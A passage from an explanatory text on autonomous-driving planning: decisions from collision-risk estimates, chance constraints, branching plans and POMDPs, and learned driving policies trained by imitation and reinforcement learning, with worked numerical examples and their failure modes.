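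MotionLM can avoid this mistake by revealing the plan step by step, so that other road users respond only to what the ego car has already done. Seff and colleagues found that this raised the forecast score by 3.7% over a forecast without the plan, while revealing the whole plan at once raised it by 8.2%. The second method is less safe, but it scored higher because the ego car's later movements in a recording help predict what the others did. Even the step-by-step method learns only from what people happened to do, so it can still mistake a coincidence for a reaction.

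### A 5% chance of stepping out

In the scene with the van, suppose the forecaster gives a pedestrian a 5% chance of stepping out within two seconds if the ego car keeps its speed. The probability that the object is a pedestrian is 0.89, so the chance that someone steps out is 0.05 × 0.89 ≈ 4.5%. If the camera's errors usually repeat from frame to frame, the probability of a pedestrian is only 0.44, and the chance that someone steps out is 2.2%.

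A forecast that a pedestrian has a 5% chance of stepping out is hard to check. If the true rate is 5%, pedestrians will usually step out in 1 to 9 of 100 recordings of similar scenes, or 1% to 9%. With 1,000 recordings, the range narrows to about 36 to 64, or 3.6% to 6.4%.

The figure also applies to only one plan for the car. If the car slows down, the pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross, and her chance of stepping out might rise to 8%. The combined probability would then be 7.1%, but the car would be moving more slowly if she stepped out.

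## Choosing a manoeuvre when the forecast is uncertain

In the van scene, there is a 4.5% chance that someone steps out if the ego car keeps its speed. To act on that figure, the planner also needs a measure of how bad each outcome would be, or a limit on how much risk it may take.

### Least expected cost

The expected cost of a plan is the average cost of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

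expected cost of plan *a* = sum over all futures *s* of *p*(*s* | *a*) × cost(*a*, *s*)

Here *p*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of future *s* if the car carries out plan *a*. Suppose slowing down costs 1, for the delay and discomfort, and a collision costs 1,000. If the pedestrian steps out, the chance of hitting her is 0.5 at full speed and 0.05 if the car has slowed. The expected costs are:

keep speed: 0.045 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 22.5

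slow down: 1 + 0.045 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 3.25

The car slows down. Even if slowing encourages the pedestrian to cross and raises the chance that she steps out to 7.1%, the penalty for slowing is only about 4.6.

If the probability that she steps out is *p*, the expected loss is 500 × *p* for keeping speed and 1 + 50 × *p* for slowing. The two are equal at *p* = 1/450, or about 0.22%. The car should slow if *p* is above this break-even probability and keep its speed if *p* is below it.

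Collisions differ in severity, so *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) combines the probability of a collision with a severity that can vary by type of impact, such as frontal or side.

The computing time grows with the number of candidate trajectories times the number of sampled futures. With 100 trajectories, 64 futures and 40 time steps, the planner has to check 256,000 scenes for collisions. The checks don't depend on each other, so a computer can do many at once.

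### A cap on collision probability

A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision instead of putting a price on it. The planner solves this problem:

minimise the expected cost, subject to *P*(collision) ≤ ε

In the scene, the collision probability is 0.045 × 0.5 = 2.25% at full speed and 0.225% if the car slows. A cap of 1% rules out staying at full speed. A cap of 0.1% rules out both plans, so the planner has no solution unless stopping is also an option.

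Many planners apply the cap on collision risk to each time step separately, as Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) do in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*. The risk over the whole trajectory can then be far higher than the cap. If the risks at 40 steps were independent, a cap of 1% per step would allow a 33% chance of a collision overall. Planners can instead cap the risk of the whole trajectory by checking sampled futures, but they need about 3,000 samples, all without a collision, to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%.

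The probability is also hard to calculate. *U-OBCA* (2026) explains that it has no explicit formula when the positions of both vehicles are uncertain, so planners use approximations. A common approximation turns the cap into extra distance. For bell-shaped errors, a 1% cap requires a gap of 2.33 standard deviations. That is 1.2 m if the standard deviation is 0.5 m, but 4.7 m if it is 2 m, which is wider than a traffic lane. Because forecasts become less certain further ahead, the required gap can exceed the space available on the road.

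Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*. They simulated 100 encounters between two cars at a junction without traffic lights. A planner with a 1% cap per time step found no solution in 14% of its planning cycles, and in those cycles it repeated its last workable command. It collided in 10% of the encounters and failed to get across in another 32%. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36%, but it also assumed the other car would always drive straight on, so better forecasts alone might have prevented many of those collisions. The cap increased computing time only slightly, from 18.0 to 22.6 milliseconds per cycle.

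The team's own planner had no collisions and always found a solution. It first calculates the probability of a collision and, if this exceeds 1%, confines the ego car to a part of its lane that the other car should not enter. But it does this only for the other car's most likely manoeuvre. The pedestrian behind the van will most likely stay put, so a planner of this kind would ignore the 5% chance that they step out.

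### Weighting the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A planner can estimate it from *M* sampled futures, where α is the share that counts as the worst:

conditional value at risk = (sum of the α × *M* highest costs) / (α × *M*)

When α = 1, this is the ordinary expected cost, and as α approaches zero, it becomes the worst-case cost. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) ranks candidate trajectories by a score that combines the average over all samples, the average over the worst ones and the spread between them.

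In the scene, with α = 5%, collisions make up 2.25 of the worst 5 percentage points at full speed, so the conditional value at risk is 2.25 / 5 × 1,000 = 450. If the car slows, the value is 1 + 0.225 / 5 × 1,000 = 46. The break-even probability falls from 0.22% to about 0.011%. Weighting a collision at 20,000 instead of 1,000 would have the same effect, so this measure adds little when all collisions are equally bad.

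It matters more when they aren't. Suppose plan A has a 1% chance of a scrape that costs 100, and plan B has a 0.1% chance of a crash that costs 1,000:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Collision probability | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average cost of the worst 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |

Plans A and B have the same expected cost. A 0.5% cap on the probability of a collision allows only plan B, because the cap ignores how severe the collision would be. Conditional value at risk favours plan A.

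The risk of a manoeuvre is hard to compute because bad outcomes are rare. If 0.225% of futures end in a collision, 1,000 samples will contain about two collisions. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in estimating expected costs. It samples dangerous behaviour more often than the forecast suggests, then gives those samples less weight to compensate.

### Plans that branch on what the car sees next

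The methods so far commit the car to one trajectory, although it will know more in half a second. A branching plan contains a separate trajectory for each forecast, but all of them begin with the same commands:

minimise the sum over branches *s* of *w*ₛ × cost(trajectory *s*), with identical commands in every branch until the branching time

Here *w*ₛ is the probability of branch *s*. Suppose the car slows for half a second, at a cost of 0.3, and can then see whether the pedestrian is about to step out. In 90% of cases she isn't, and the car speeds up again. In the other 10% it keeps slowing, for a total cost of 1. The average cost of slowing is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37. If the remaining collision risk is the same as before, it adds 2.25, giving an expected cost of 2.62, compared with 3.25 for slowing the whole way.

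The number of branches grows quickly with the number of road users, and faster if the plan branches repeatedly. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of branches by merging similar forecasts. It works out where the self-driving car could safely drive under each forecast, then merges those that leave it nearly the same space.

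The team compared planners with and without this treatment of uncertainty in 100 simulated merges into a gap, with three other vehicles:

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory, for the likeliest forecast | 87% | 7% | 6% | 36 ms |
| One trajectory, safe under four forecasts | 87% | 13% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Four branches, one per forecast | 92% | 7% | 1% | 233 ms |
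| Two branches, after merging forecasts | 96% | 4% | 0% | 64 ms |

Planning for several forecasts at once prevented the collisions, and branching avoided most of the extra caution, but the sample is small. Six collisions in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of 2% to 13%, and zero collisions in 100 runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 4%.

Some of the improvement may also come from other differences between the planners. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar pair of planners in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan. With learned forecasts, the single-forecast planner collided in 10 to 16% of scenes and the branching planner in 2 to 8%. But when both received perfect forecasts, which left no uncertainty to handle, the rates were still 12% and 2%.

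A branching plan also depends on when the car will know enough to choose. In one junction scene, Bouzidi and Derajic's team estimated that the car would need 1.7 seconds to know enough, but it could keep both options open for only 0.9 seconds. Their planner replaced the faster option with a more cautious one. Most branching planners don't explicitly consider what might be hidden from view, according to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

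### The decision process behind these methods

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes the whole problem of acting on incomplete information. It specifies the possible states of the scene, the car's possible actions, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, what the sensors are likely to report in each state, and the costs. The car doesn't know the true state, so it keeps a belief *b*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The lowest expected cost from then on is:

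*V*(*b*) = minimum over actions *a* of [ *C*(*b*, *a*) + γ × sum over observations *o* of *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) × *V*(*b*′) ]

*C*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate cost, *b*′ is the belief after action *a* and observation *o*, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later costs less weight. If there is only one decision to make, the planner chooses the action with the least expected cost. A plan with one branching point lets the car use one observation to decide how to continue. Planners can also apply chance constraints and conditional value at risk to the same process, though these change the goal.

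*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses this approach for a scene much like the one with the van. The unknown state includes whether a pedestrian is there, her position and speed, and how near the car will be when she starts to move.

Because the formula includes future observations, an action can be worthwhile even if it only improves the view, such as moving half a metre to the left to see past the van. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes a planner of this kind for driving when it is uncertain whether a pedestrian will cross. The planner gathers information about the pedestrian's intention when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

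Finding an exact solution in traffic takes too much computation. With nine possible manoeuvres and four decisions, there are 9⁴ = 6,561 sequences of actions. If the car could make any of ten observations after each decision, there would be 90⁴, or about 66 million, sequences of actions and observations. Planners therefore sample a fixed number of possible futures. In 2018, the planner in *PORCA* could revise a car's speed among many pedestrians three times a second.

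Jin and colleagues use a shortcut called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. The planner can then solve each of 64 sampled futures separately and average the results. On nuPlan, it took 9 to 14 milliseconds per plan, compared with 503 for an earlier POMDP planner and 259 for a parallel version of that planner. Its driving scores were similar or slightly better. Much of the speedup came from code that handles many futures at once. The times are for a server processor and exclude perception and forecasting.

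The shortcut has a drawback in the van example. The planner assumes that everything will be known after its first action, so it has little reason to sacrifice anything for a better view later.

### When small probabilities decide

When the risk is 4.5%, the decision to slow down is easy. Even if the forecaster underestimated that risk tenfold, at 0.45%, its estimate would still be above the break-even probability of 0.22%.

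Near the break-even point, the same error changes the decision. Suppose a pedestrian has a 0.5% chance of stepping out and the forecaster gives 0.05%:

| | Keep speed | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost by the forecast (0.05%) | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| True expected cost (0.5%) | 2.50 | 1.25 |

The car keeps its speed, although this is twice as bad overall as slowing. In 100,000 such encounters it would hit 250 people, compared with 25 if it slowed each time.

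Safety therefore depends on distinguishing a pedestrian with a 0.1% chance of stepping out from one with a 0.5% chance. A model can fail to do this even if its probabilities are accurate on average, and there is little data for making the distinction. Among 100 recordings of similar pedestrians, most likely none would step out in either case. Among 1,000, engineers would expect one to step out in the first case and five in the second, but they would still confuse the two cases about one time in ten by chance.

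Estimates of collision risk can be far too low. Serfling and colleagues simulated a small robot in a corridor full of pedestrians and deliberately gave its planner overconfident position estimates and forecasts. In the most crowded version, the planner estimated an average collision risk of 0.09%, but the robot was in collision with someone 4.8% of the time. In tests reported in *SAFER* (2026), the median of a learned estimate of collision probability stayed below 2% until impact. The estimate rose above 50% in the last 1.6 seconds in only 5% of the collisions with pedestrians.

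Adding a large margin of error to every forecast is not a safe remedy, because it can lower the predicted risk of a collision. Suppose the forecast puts a pedestrian in the middle of the car's path, which is 2 m wide. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the probability that she is in the path is 68%. With a standard deviation of 10 m, it falls to 8%, because the forecast spreads her possible positions over a much larger area. Serfling and colleagues observed this effect, known as probability dilution. When they exaggerated the uncertainty in both the pedestrians' positions and the robot's own, the predicted risk halved, the robot sped up, and its success rate fell from 95% to 67%.

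### Compared with a fixed rule

An engineer could avoid these estimates with a rule such as "slow down for anyone within a metre of the kerb." This rule is much easier to check. A tester can place a dummy 0.9 m from the kerb and see whether the car slows, whereas no single test can show whether 0.1% was the right probability. But the rule treats every pedestrian near the kerb alike.

Suppose that of 1,000 pedestrians near the kerb, 980 have a 0.05% chance of stepping out and 20 have a 5% chance:

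| Policy | Times slowed | Expected collisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slow down | 0 | 0.75 | 745 |
| Slow down for everyone | 1,000 | 0.07 | 1,075 |
| Slow down above 0.22% | 20 | 0.30 | 315 |

The policy based on probabilities has the lowest total cost, but following the rule results in a quarter as many collisions. Which is better depends on the cost assigned to a collision. If that cost is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.022%, and a car that minimises expected cost slows down for everyone, as it would under the rule.

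### Who sets the costs

Engineers choose the penalty for a collision by hand, and critics can fairly object that nobody knows the right value. A penalty of 1,000 treats hitting a person as only as bad as slowing down 1,000 times, which is surely too low. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the break-even probability is about 1 in 450,000, and no realistic set of recordings could show whether the probability for a particular kind of pedestrian is above or below that.

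Methods that avoid explicit penalties still require judgement. Someone has to choose the cap in a chance constraint and the share α in conditional value at risk. The kerb rule also implies a weighting, because slowing for a pedestrian with a 0.05% chance of stepping out only makes sense if a collision is at least 4,400 times as bad as slowing down. Explicit penalties at least let other people see the judgement and dispute it.

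In many situations, the exact penalty assigned to a collision doesn't affect the decision. For example, if there is a 4.5% chance that someone will step out, the car slows for any penalty above about 50. Engineers can vary the penalty to see which decisions change. Alternatively, they can train a network on human driving so that it learns to choose the manoeuvre directly.

### Planners that freeze

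A cautious planner may stop in dense traffic and never find a good moment to move. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 0.5 to waiting another second and 1,000 to a collision. If moving off carries a 0.1% risk of a collision, the expected penalty is 1, so the planner waits. A second later, the calculation gives the same result. A planner that rejects any path above a set collision probability can also get stuck, because the combined forecasts for a crowd can rule out every path.

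Better estimates of uncertainty help with part of the problem. When Shah and colleagues divided one forecaster's overly wide variances by four, the car's progress along the route rose from 60% to 70% of the human driver's, but the time to collision, a measure of the safety margin, fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. With so few scenes, both changes could be partly due to chance. Branching plans also appear to help, given the drop in abandoned merges from 13% to 4%.

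Neither remedy deals with a deeper cause of freezing, which is a planner that doesn't account for cooperation. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot with such a planner can freeze even with perfect forecasts of each person's path. People make room for each other, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed leaves out the gap that would open if the robot moved.

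The usual solution is to forecast everyone's movements jointly, including their reactions to the robot. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner that did this performed about as well as human operators at nearly one person per square metre, while a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. But joint planning can require a great deal of computation. Trautman (2017) calculates in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that covering all the possibilities by sampling takes on the order of 2^(2 × people × time steps) samples, which is about 10³⁰ for five people and ten steps. He proposes a method that needs far fewer.

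Relying on cooperation is also riskier for a car than for a small robot. If the planner assumes that the pedestrian behind the van will wait and she doesn't, a car at 14 m/s has at most two seconds to correct the mistake.

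## Training a network to make the driving decision

The planners in the last section required engineers to choose a cost for every outcome. Engineers can instead train a network to make the driving decision itself, using either recordings of human driving or trial and error in a simulator. The trained network is called a policy, which means that it turns any situation into an action or a trajectory.

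### Imitating recorded drivers

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a human driver did. The idea goes back to ALVINN, the small road-following network that Dean Pomerleau described in 1989. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give the usual training penalty:

loss = (1 / *N*) × sum over *N* recorded moments of (π(*o*) − *a*)²

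Here π(*o*) is the policy's action for the observations *o*, and *a* is the human driver's action. As with the forecaster at the T-junction, this loss favours an average. If eight of ten drivers keep their speed beside the van and two brake at 2 m/s², braking at 0.4 m/s² minimises the loss. The loss also penalises braking 1 m/s² too little and 1 m/s² too much equally, although only braking too little endangers the pedestrian.

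At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested how well a network could learn to drive by imitation in *ChauffeurNet*. Their network received a simplified view from above, with the road, traffic lights, route and a box for each road user, and produced a trajectory for a conventional controller to follow. They trained it on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. With imitation alone, the network still got stuck behind or hit a vehicle parked on a narrow street, even though it could have driven around the vehicle.

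### Why small errors compound

Human drivers rarely let the car drift half a metre towards the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. If a network trained on them makes a small steering error, the car reaches a position slightly different from those in the recordings, where the network's next error is likely to be larger.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly mistakes can accumulate. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations that the human met, the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can grow in proportion to *T*²ε instead of *T*ε. With ε = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, the policy would make an average of 0.1 mistakes over 10 seconds if each one left the rest of the drive unaffected. If the first mistake led to a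 situation in which every later decision was also wrong, the average would be 4.9. Over 20 seconds it would be about 19, so doubling the time nearly quadruples the mistakes.

Errors can be worse when actions are continuous, as in steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with time even in systems that look harmless. For example, if a 1 cm offset grew by 10% with each decision, it would reach 1.2 m after 50 decisions, or 5 seconds. This is a worst-case result, and a real car in a wide lane may tolerate larger errors. But changing the training procedure alone can't rule out exponential growth, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). That paper studies two other remedies: letting the policy commit to several actions at a time, and collecting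 demonstrations that explore more situations.

Ross and colleagues' own remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The policy drives, an expert labels each situation it encountered with the right action, and the training program adds these labels to the data and retrains the policy. After enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to *T*, provided the expert could quickly recover from the policy's errors. However, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Mistakes* that expert labels for arbitrary driving situations are often too expensive.

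Bansal and colleagues made artificial examples of a car returning to its route. They shifted the car by up to half a metre in each direction in a recorded scene, turned it by up to 60°, and computed a smooth path back to the recorded route. They also added a penalty for overlapping with other road users, because the recordings contained no collisions to learn from. Gong and colleagues ran the planner in simulation and, when it made mistakes, looked for earlier moments when another candidate trajectory would still have worked. They trained the planner on those trajectories, along with older corrections so that it wouldn't forget them.

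### Rewarding good outcomes in simulation

Reinforcement learning needs no human action to copy. The policy tries actions in a simulator, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses this reward at each step:

reward = *h* + (1 − *d*) × [*g* + (1/110) × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₆]

The term *h* is a penalty for a serious event such as a collision, and *d* is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise. The term *g* is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores *q* lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, compliance with rules and comfort. If all six are 0.9, their product is 0.53, but if any one is 0, the product is 0, so good comfort can't make up for breaking a rule. A run has 110 steps and lasts 22 seconds.

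The policy outputs a probability distribution over how fast to change the acceleration and the steering angle, and during training the program draws actions from it at random. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Training raises the probability of actions that bring more reward than the critic estimated and lowers the probability of those that bring less. The algorithm, PPO, limits how much the policy can change in one update. Xiaomi ran 196,608 simulated worlds in parallel and finished training in about 21 hours. If every run had lasted its full 22 seconds, the training would amount to about 330 years of driving.

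The policy trains in the situations its own errors lead to, so it can learn to recover from them. But it learns how traffic behaves from the simulator. In DriveZero's standard training, other vehicles follow an approximation of the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego car does. A policy trained this way can't learn that slowing down may encourage the pedestrian behind the van to cross. Rewards can also be too simple. Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding only progress and avoiding collisions may encourage risky driving.

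### Generating and scoring trajectories

Diffusion models avoid averaging different manoeuvres by learning to turn random noise into a trajectory. Suppose a human passed a parked car 1.0 m left of the lane centre. The training program mixes that position with random noise, here 0.5:

noisy position = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 m

It does the same for every point of the trajectory. The network receives the noisy trajectory, the scene and the noise level, and must predict the noise. The penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and the true 0.5. To plan, the program starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of several steps. One sample of starting noise may lead to a path around the parked car and another to a stop behind it. Gong and colleagues count DiffusionDrive and Diffusion Planner among the recent planners of this type.

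Another approach is to score many complete trajectories and choose the best. The network can learn the scores from human driving, as Chen and colleagues describe. Training penalises the network unless it gives the human's trajectory a lower cost than the alternatives by some margin. If the human's trajectory has a cost of 3, an alternative has a cost of 2.5 and the margin is 1, the penalty is 3 − 2.5 + 1 = 1.5. This replaces the hand-chosen costs of the last section with costs inferred from drivers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ZTRS*, instead trained a planner to score trajectories from raw sensor data without any imitation.

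### UniAD: five tasks in one network

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, built UniAD, an end-to-end model that keeps the familiar steps but trains them together. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point. It converts images from six cameras into a grid of features seen from above, which its five parts then use:

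1. The tracking part carries one object query for each road user from frame to frame, plus an extra one for the ego car.
2. The mapping part has queries for lanes, lane dividers and crossings, and also marks the drivable area.
3. The forecasting part combines both sets of queries and predicts several paths for every road user at once, including the ego car, so that each can affect the others.
4. The occupancy part predicts which cells of the grid each road user will cover at each future moment.
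5. The planning part takes the ego car's query and a command (left, right or straight on), looks up the relevant grid features and outputs a trajectory.

Hu and colleagues first trained only the tracking and mapping parts, for 6 passes through the data, because this made training more stable. They then trained all five parts together for 20 passes. The parts pass queries to each other instead of finished boxes, so backpropagation can carry an error in the planned trajectory back to the tracker. In a few cases the planner chose a reasonable path even though the tracker had missed an object.

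UniAD also has a hand-written step, an optimiser that shifts the network's trajectory away from cells that the occupancy part predicts will be occupied. A penalty keeps the adjusted trajectory close to the original. In one test, this step lowered the collision rate at 3 seconds from 1.39% to 1.05% but increased the distance between the planned trajectory and the human driver's from 1.76 to 1.81 m.

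With the planning part alone, the average collision rate was 0.77%. Adding tracking, mapping and forecasting lowered it to 0.72%, and adding an occupancy forecast lowered it to 0.43%. Some of the last improvement may come from the optimiser, which needs the occupancy forecast. These rates come from comparing planned trajectories with recorded traffic. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024) examines whether a planner could do well in such tests using only the car's own motion.

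### Self-play, teachers and language

UniAD learned to plan from human trajectories, but several models from 2025 and 2026 use few or none. In self-play, the same policy controls many cars in a simulator and learns from their interactions. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Its simulator produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors.

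Cars that learn only from each other may develop habits that work among themselves but confuse people. To prevent this, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for driving differently from people, based on 30 minutes of human driving data. Comparable imitation methods use about 1,250 hours, or 2,500 times as much.

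Self-play is fast because the simulator provides positions and speeds directly instead of rendering camera images. A car on the road doesn't receive this data directly, so the learned skill has to be transferred to a network that works from images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) combine self-play with DAgger, using a policy that receives positions to teach one that receives simplified images. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) transfer a self-play policy to a camera model without expert demonstrations.

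DriveZero also uses the policy described above, which receives exact positions, as a teacher for a camera-only student network. The teacher drives on for 20 steps from each recorded scene, and the student learns to reproduce the resulting trajectory. The student proposes 64 trajectories, and training adjusts only the one closest to the teacher's. A separate part of the network scores all 64 for collisions, progress, comfort and three other qualities, and the car follows the one with the best score.

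A student trained to copy the teacher at first scored 93.6 out of 100, slightly below the 93.9 of one trained to copy humans. Its score rose to 94.4 when the teacher also showed how to drive to other destinations from the same starting point, which a recording of one human trip can't show. Xiaomi has tried the teacher in real traffic on a small fleet, using positions from the cars' own perception systems. It has published a video of the trial but no failure rates.

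Other planners build on language models, which bring general knowledge from text. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) feeds a language model the lanes and road users as if they were words. The model can choose a trajectory about 20 times a second, or about 10 times a second if it writes a short explanation first. Earlier language planners produced 2 to 3 plans a second. A car moving at 14 m/s travels 7 m between plans at 2 plans a second, and 1.4 m at 10 plans a second. The written explanation may not reflect how the model made its choice.

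### What a planner's probabilities mean

The probabilities in the earlier sections, such as a 5% chance that a pedestrian steps out, described the world. Many learned planners also output probabilities, but these describe the planner's own choice. They come from a softmax over a fixed set of trajectories, or from how often a diffusion model generates each manoeuvre.

Suppose 90% of recorded drivers kept their speed beside a van like the one in the example. A perfectly calibrated imitation policy would give "keep speed" a probability of 0.90. It would also give 0.90 on an empty street if 10% of drivers there slowed down for no clear reason, even though the chance of a collision at full speed is 2.25% beside the van and almost zero on the empty street. Under the costs in the last section, the car should slow down beside the van, but the policy gives that action a probability of only 0.10. A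 limit on collision probability can't be applied to the policy's outputs, because they estimate how often drivers choose each action, not how often a collision follows.

The numbers may not even match how often drivers choose each manoeuvre. Ghosh and colleagues train their planner towards a target probability for each trajectory *k* in its set:

target for *k* = e^(−*D*ₖ) / (sum of e^(−*D*) over all trajectories)

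*D*ₖ is the squared distance between trajectory *k* and the human's trajectory. Suppose the human slowed down, and the values of *D* are 0.1 for "slow down", 1.5 for "keep speed" and 4 for "stop". The targets are then 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02. "Keep speed" gets 0.19 because it is close to the human's trajectory, even if no driver in that situation would have chosen it.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has yet another distribution, which favours the actions that earned the most reward in training. A high probability for an action doesn't mean that the action is likely to be safe. If another car pulls out so close that a crash is likely whatever the self-driving car does, the policy may still give braking a probability of 99%.

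Other parts of the model can still provide information about risk. UniAD still forecasts paths and occupied cells. DriveZero's critic estimates future reward, with a separate output for each term of the reward. If one output covered only collisions, with a penalty of 1 for each and no discount for later ones, a value of −0.02 would mean a 2% chance of a collision, at least in the simulator's traffic. While driving, DriveZero can draw up to 63 alternatives to the policy's most likely action, simulate one second of each, and add the critic's estimate of the reward that follows. It switches only if an alternative is better by a set margin. The student's collision score could also indicate risk, but engineers would have to check its calibration, as with a detector's score, before treating it as a crash probability.

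### Copying the previous action

Drivers mostly keep doing what they did a moment ago, so a policy can predict their actions well by repeating the last one. Wen and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a red light. If it waits for 99 frames and moves off in the next, repeating the last action is wrong only once in 100 frames. On the road, the policy would repeat its own last action and never move off. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls this the inertia problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes the opposite, more dangerous case, in which a moving car keeps moving when a pedestrian appears and brakes late or not at all.

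This failure shows up as low error on recordings but poor driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) cites a video game experiment with two networks, only one of which received the car's past path. That network predicted human driving better but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the counts varied widely.

Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples. They warn that a network may otherwise learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. Wen and colleagues instead gave more weight to the moments when the driver's action changes. Suppose 1% of frames contain a change. A policy that always copies the previous action then has an error of 1%, so it scores better than a policy that responds to the road but has an error of 2%, spread evenly over all frames. If each change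 counts ten times, the copying policy's error rises to about 9%, while the other policy's stays at 2%.

### Learning a cue instead of the cause

A policy can also learn to rely on a cue, other than the car's own motion, that accompanies the right action but isn't a reason for it. In de Haan and colleagues' example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This works on every recording, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

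Engineers can expose such a shortcut by changing one thing at a time. If covering the light changes the policy's decision and removing the pedestrian does not, the policy relies on the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues build this test into training. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking an expert about the situations where decisions based on different subsets disagree most. The expert had to answer far fewer questions than with DAgger.

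More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light comes on with braking in all of them. There is still no general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known case has needed either its own fix or the expensive method of asking an expert while the policy drives, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

### Adopting human faults

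A network trained to imitate drivers copies their bad habits as closely as their good ones. If 60% of recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at 2 m/s and the rest stop, a policy trained with the squared-error loss will cross the line at 1.2 m/s. Comparing the policy with the recordings won't reveal the fault, because the recordings contain it too, so testers have to compare the car's speed at the line with what the law requires.

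One remedy is to remove such examples from the training data. Another is the two-step training that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, in which the network first imitates good drivers and then goes through reinforcement learning with explicit safety rewards. Those rewards must be large enough to outweigh the time lost by stopping. In a reward like DriveZero's, a goal bonus of 1 loses 1% of its value for each step of delay. If the goal is 50 steps beyond the stop sign, a full stop that takes 10 extra steps lowers the bonus from 0.605 to 0.547, a loss of 0.058. Rolling through sets the rule score to zero for perhaps three steps, which lowers the total reward by at most 3/110 = 0.027. The policy would therefore learn to roll through, like the human drivers, unless engineers added a separate penalty of more than about 0.03 for crossing the line without stopping.

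## Deciding how much to learn and where to keep fixed rules

If a learned driving policy rolls through stop signs, engineers can either change its training, as in the last section, or leave the network as it is and add a rule outside it that stops the car at the line. Companies disagree about how much of the driving such rules should govern, and each has a financial stake in the design it recommends.

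### The case for learning almost everything

Ashok Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, argues in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that people find it very hard to write down what they want from a driver. In one example, a large puddle covers the car's lane. One rule might be to avoid puddles, and another to stay out of the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the car can see. Tesla's car drove around the puddle through the empty oncoming lane, although nobody had written a rule for puddles.

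Elluswamy's other main argument is that fixed interfaces lose information. In an earlier talk with the same title, he showed one car waiting for chickens to cross the road and another backing up and driving around geese that were standing still. The movement of the birds' legs helps to tell the two cases apart. If perception passes on only "bird, 12 m, standing still", the planner never receives that cue. Engineers could add what Elluswamy calls a "chicken leg detector", but they would need another patch for the next animal. He accepts that one part of the system can pass probabilities to the next, but says this doesn't work very well in practice.

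A network can also react to signs that engineers would be unlikely to think of listing. In another of Tesla's recordings, the car ahead began to skid away from the Tesla's path. A forecast that only extended that car's current motion would have shown no danger, but the Tesla slowed down before the other car hit a barrier.

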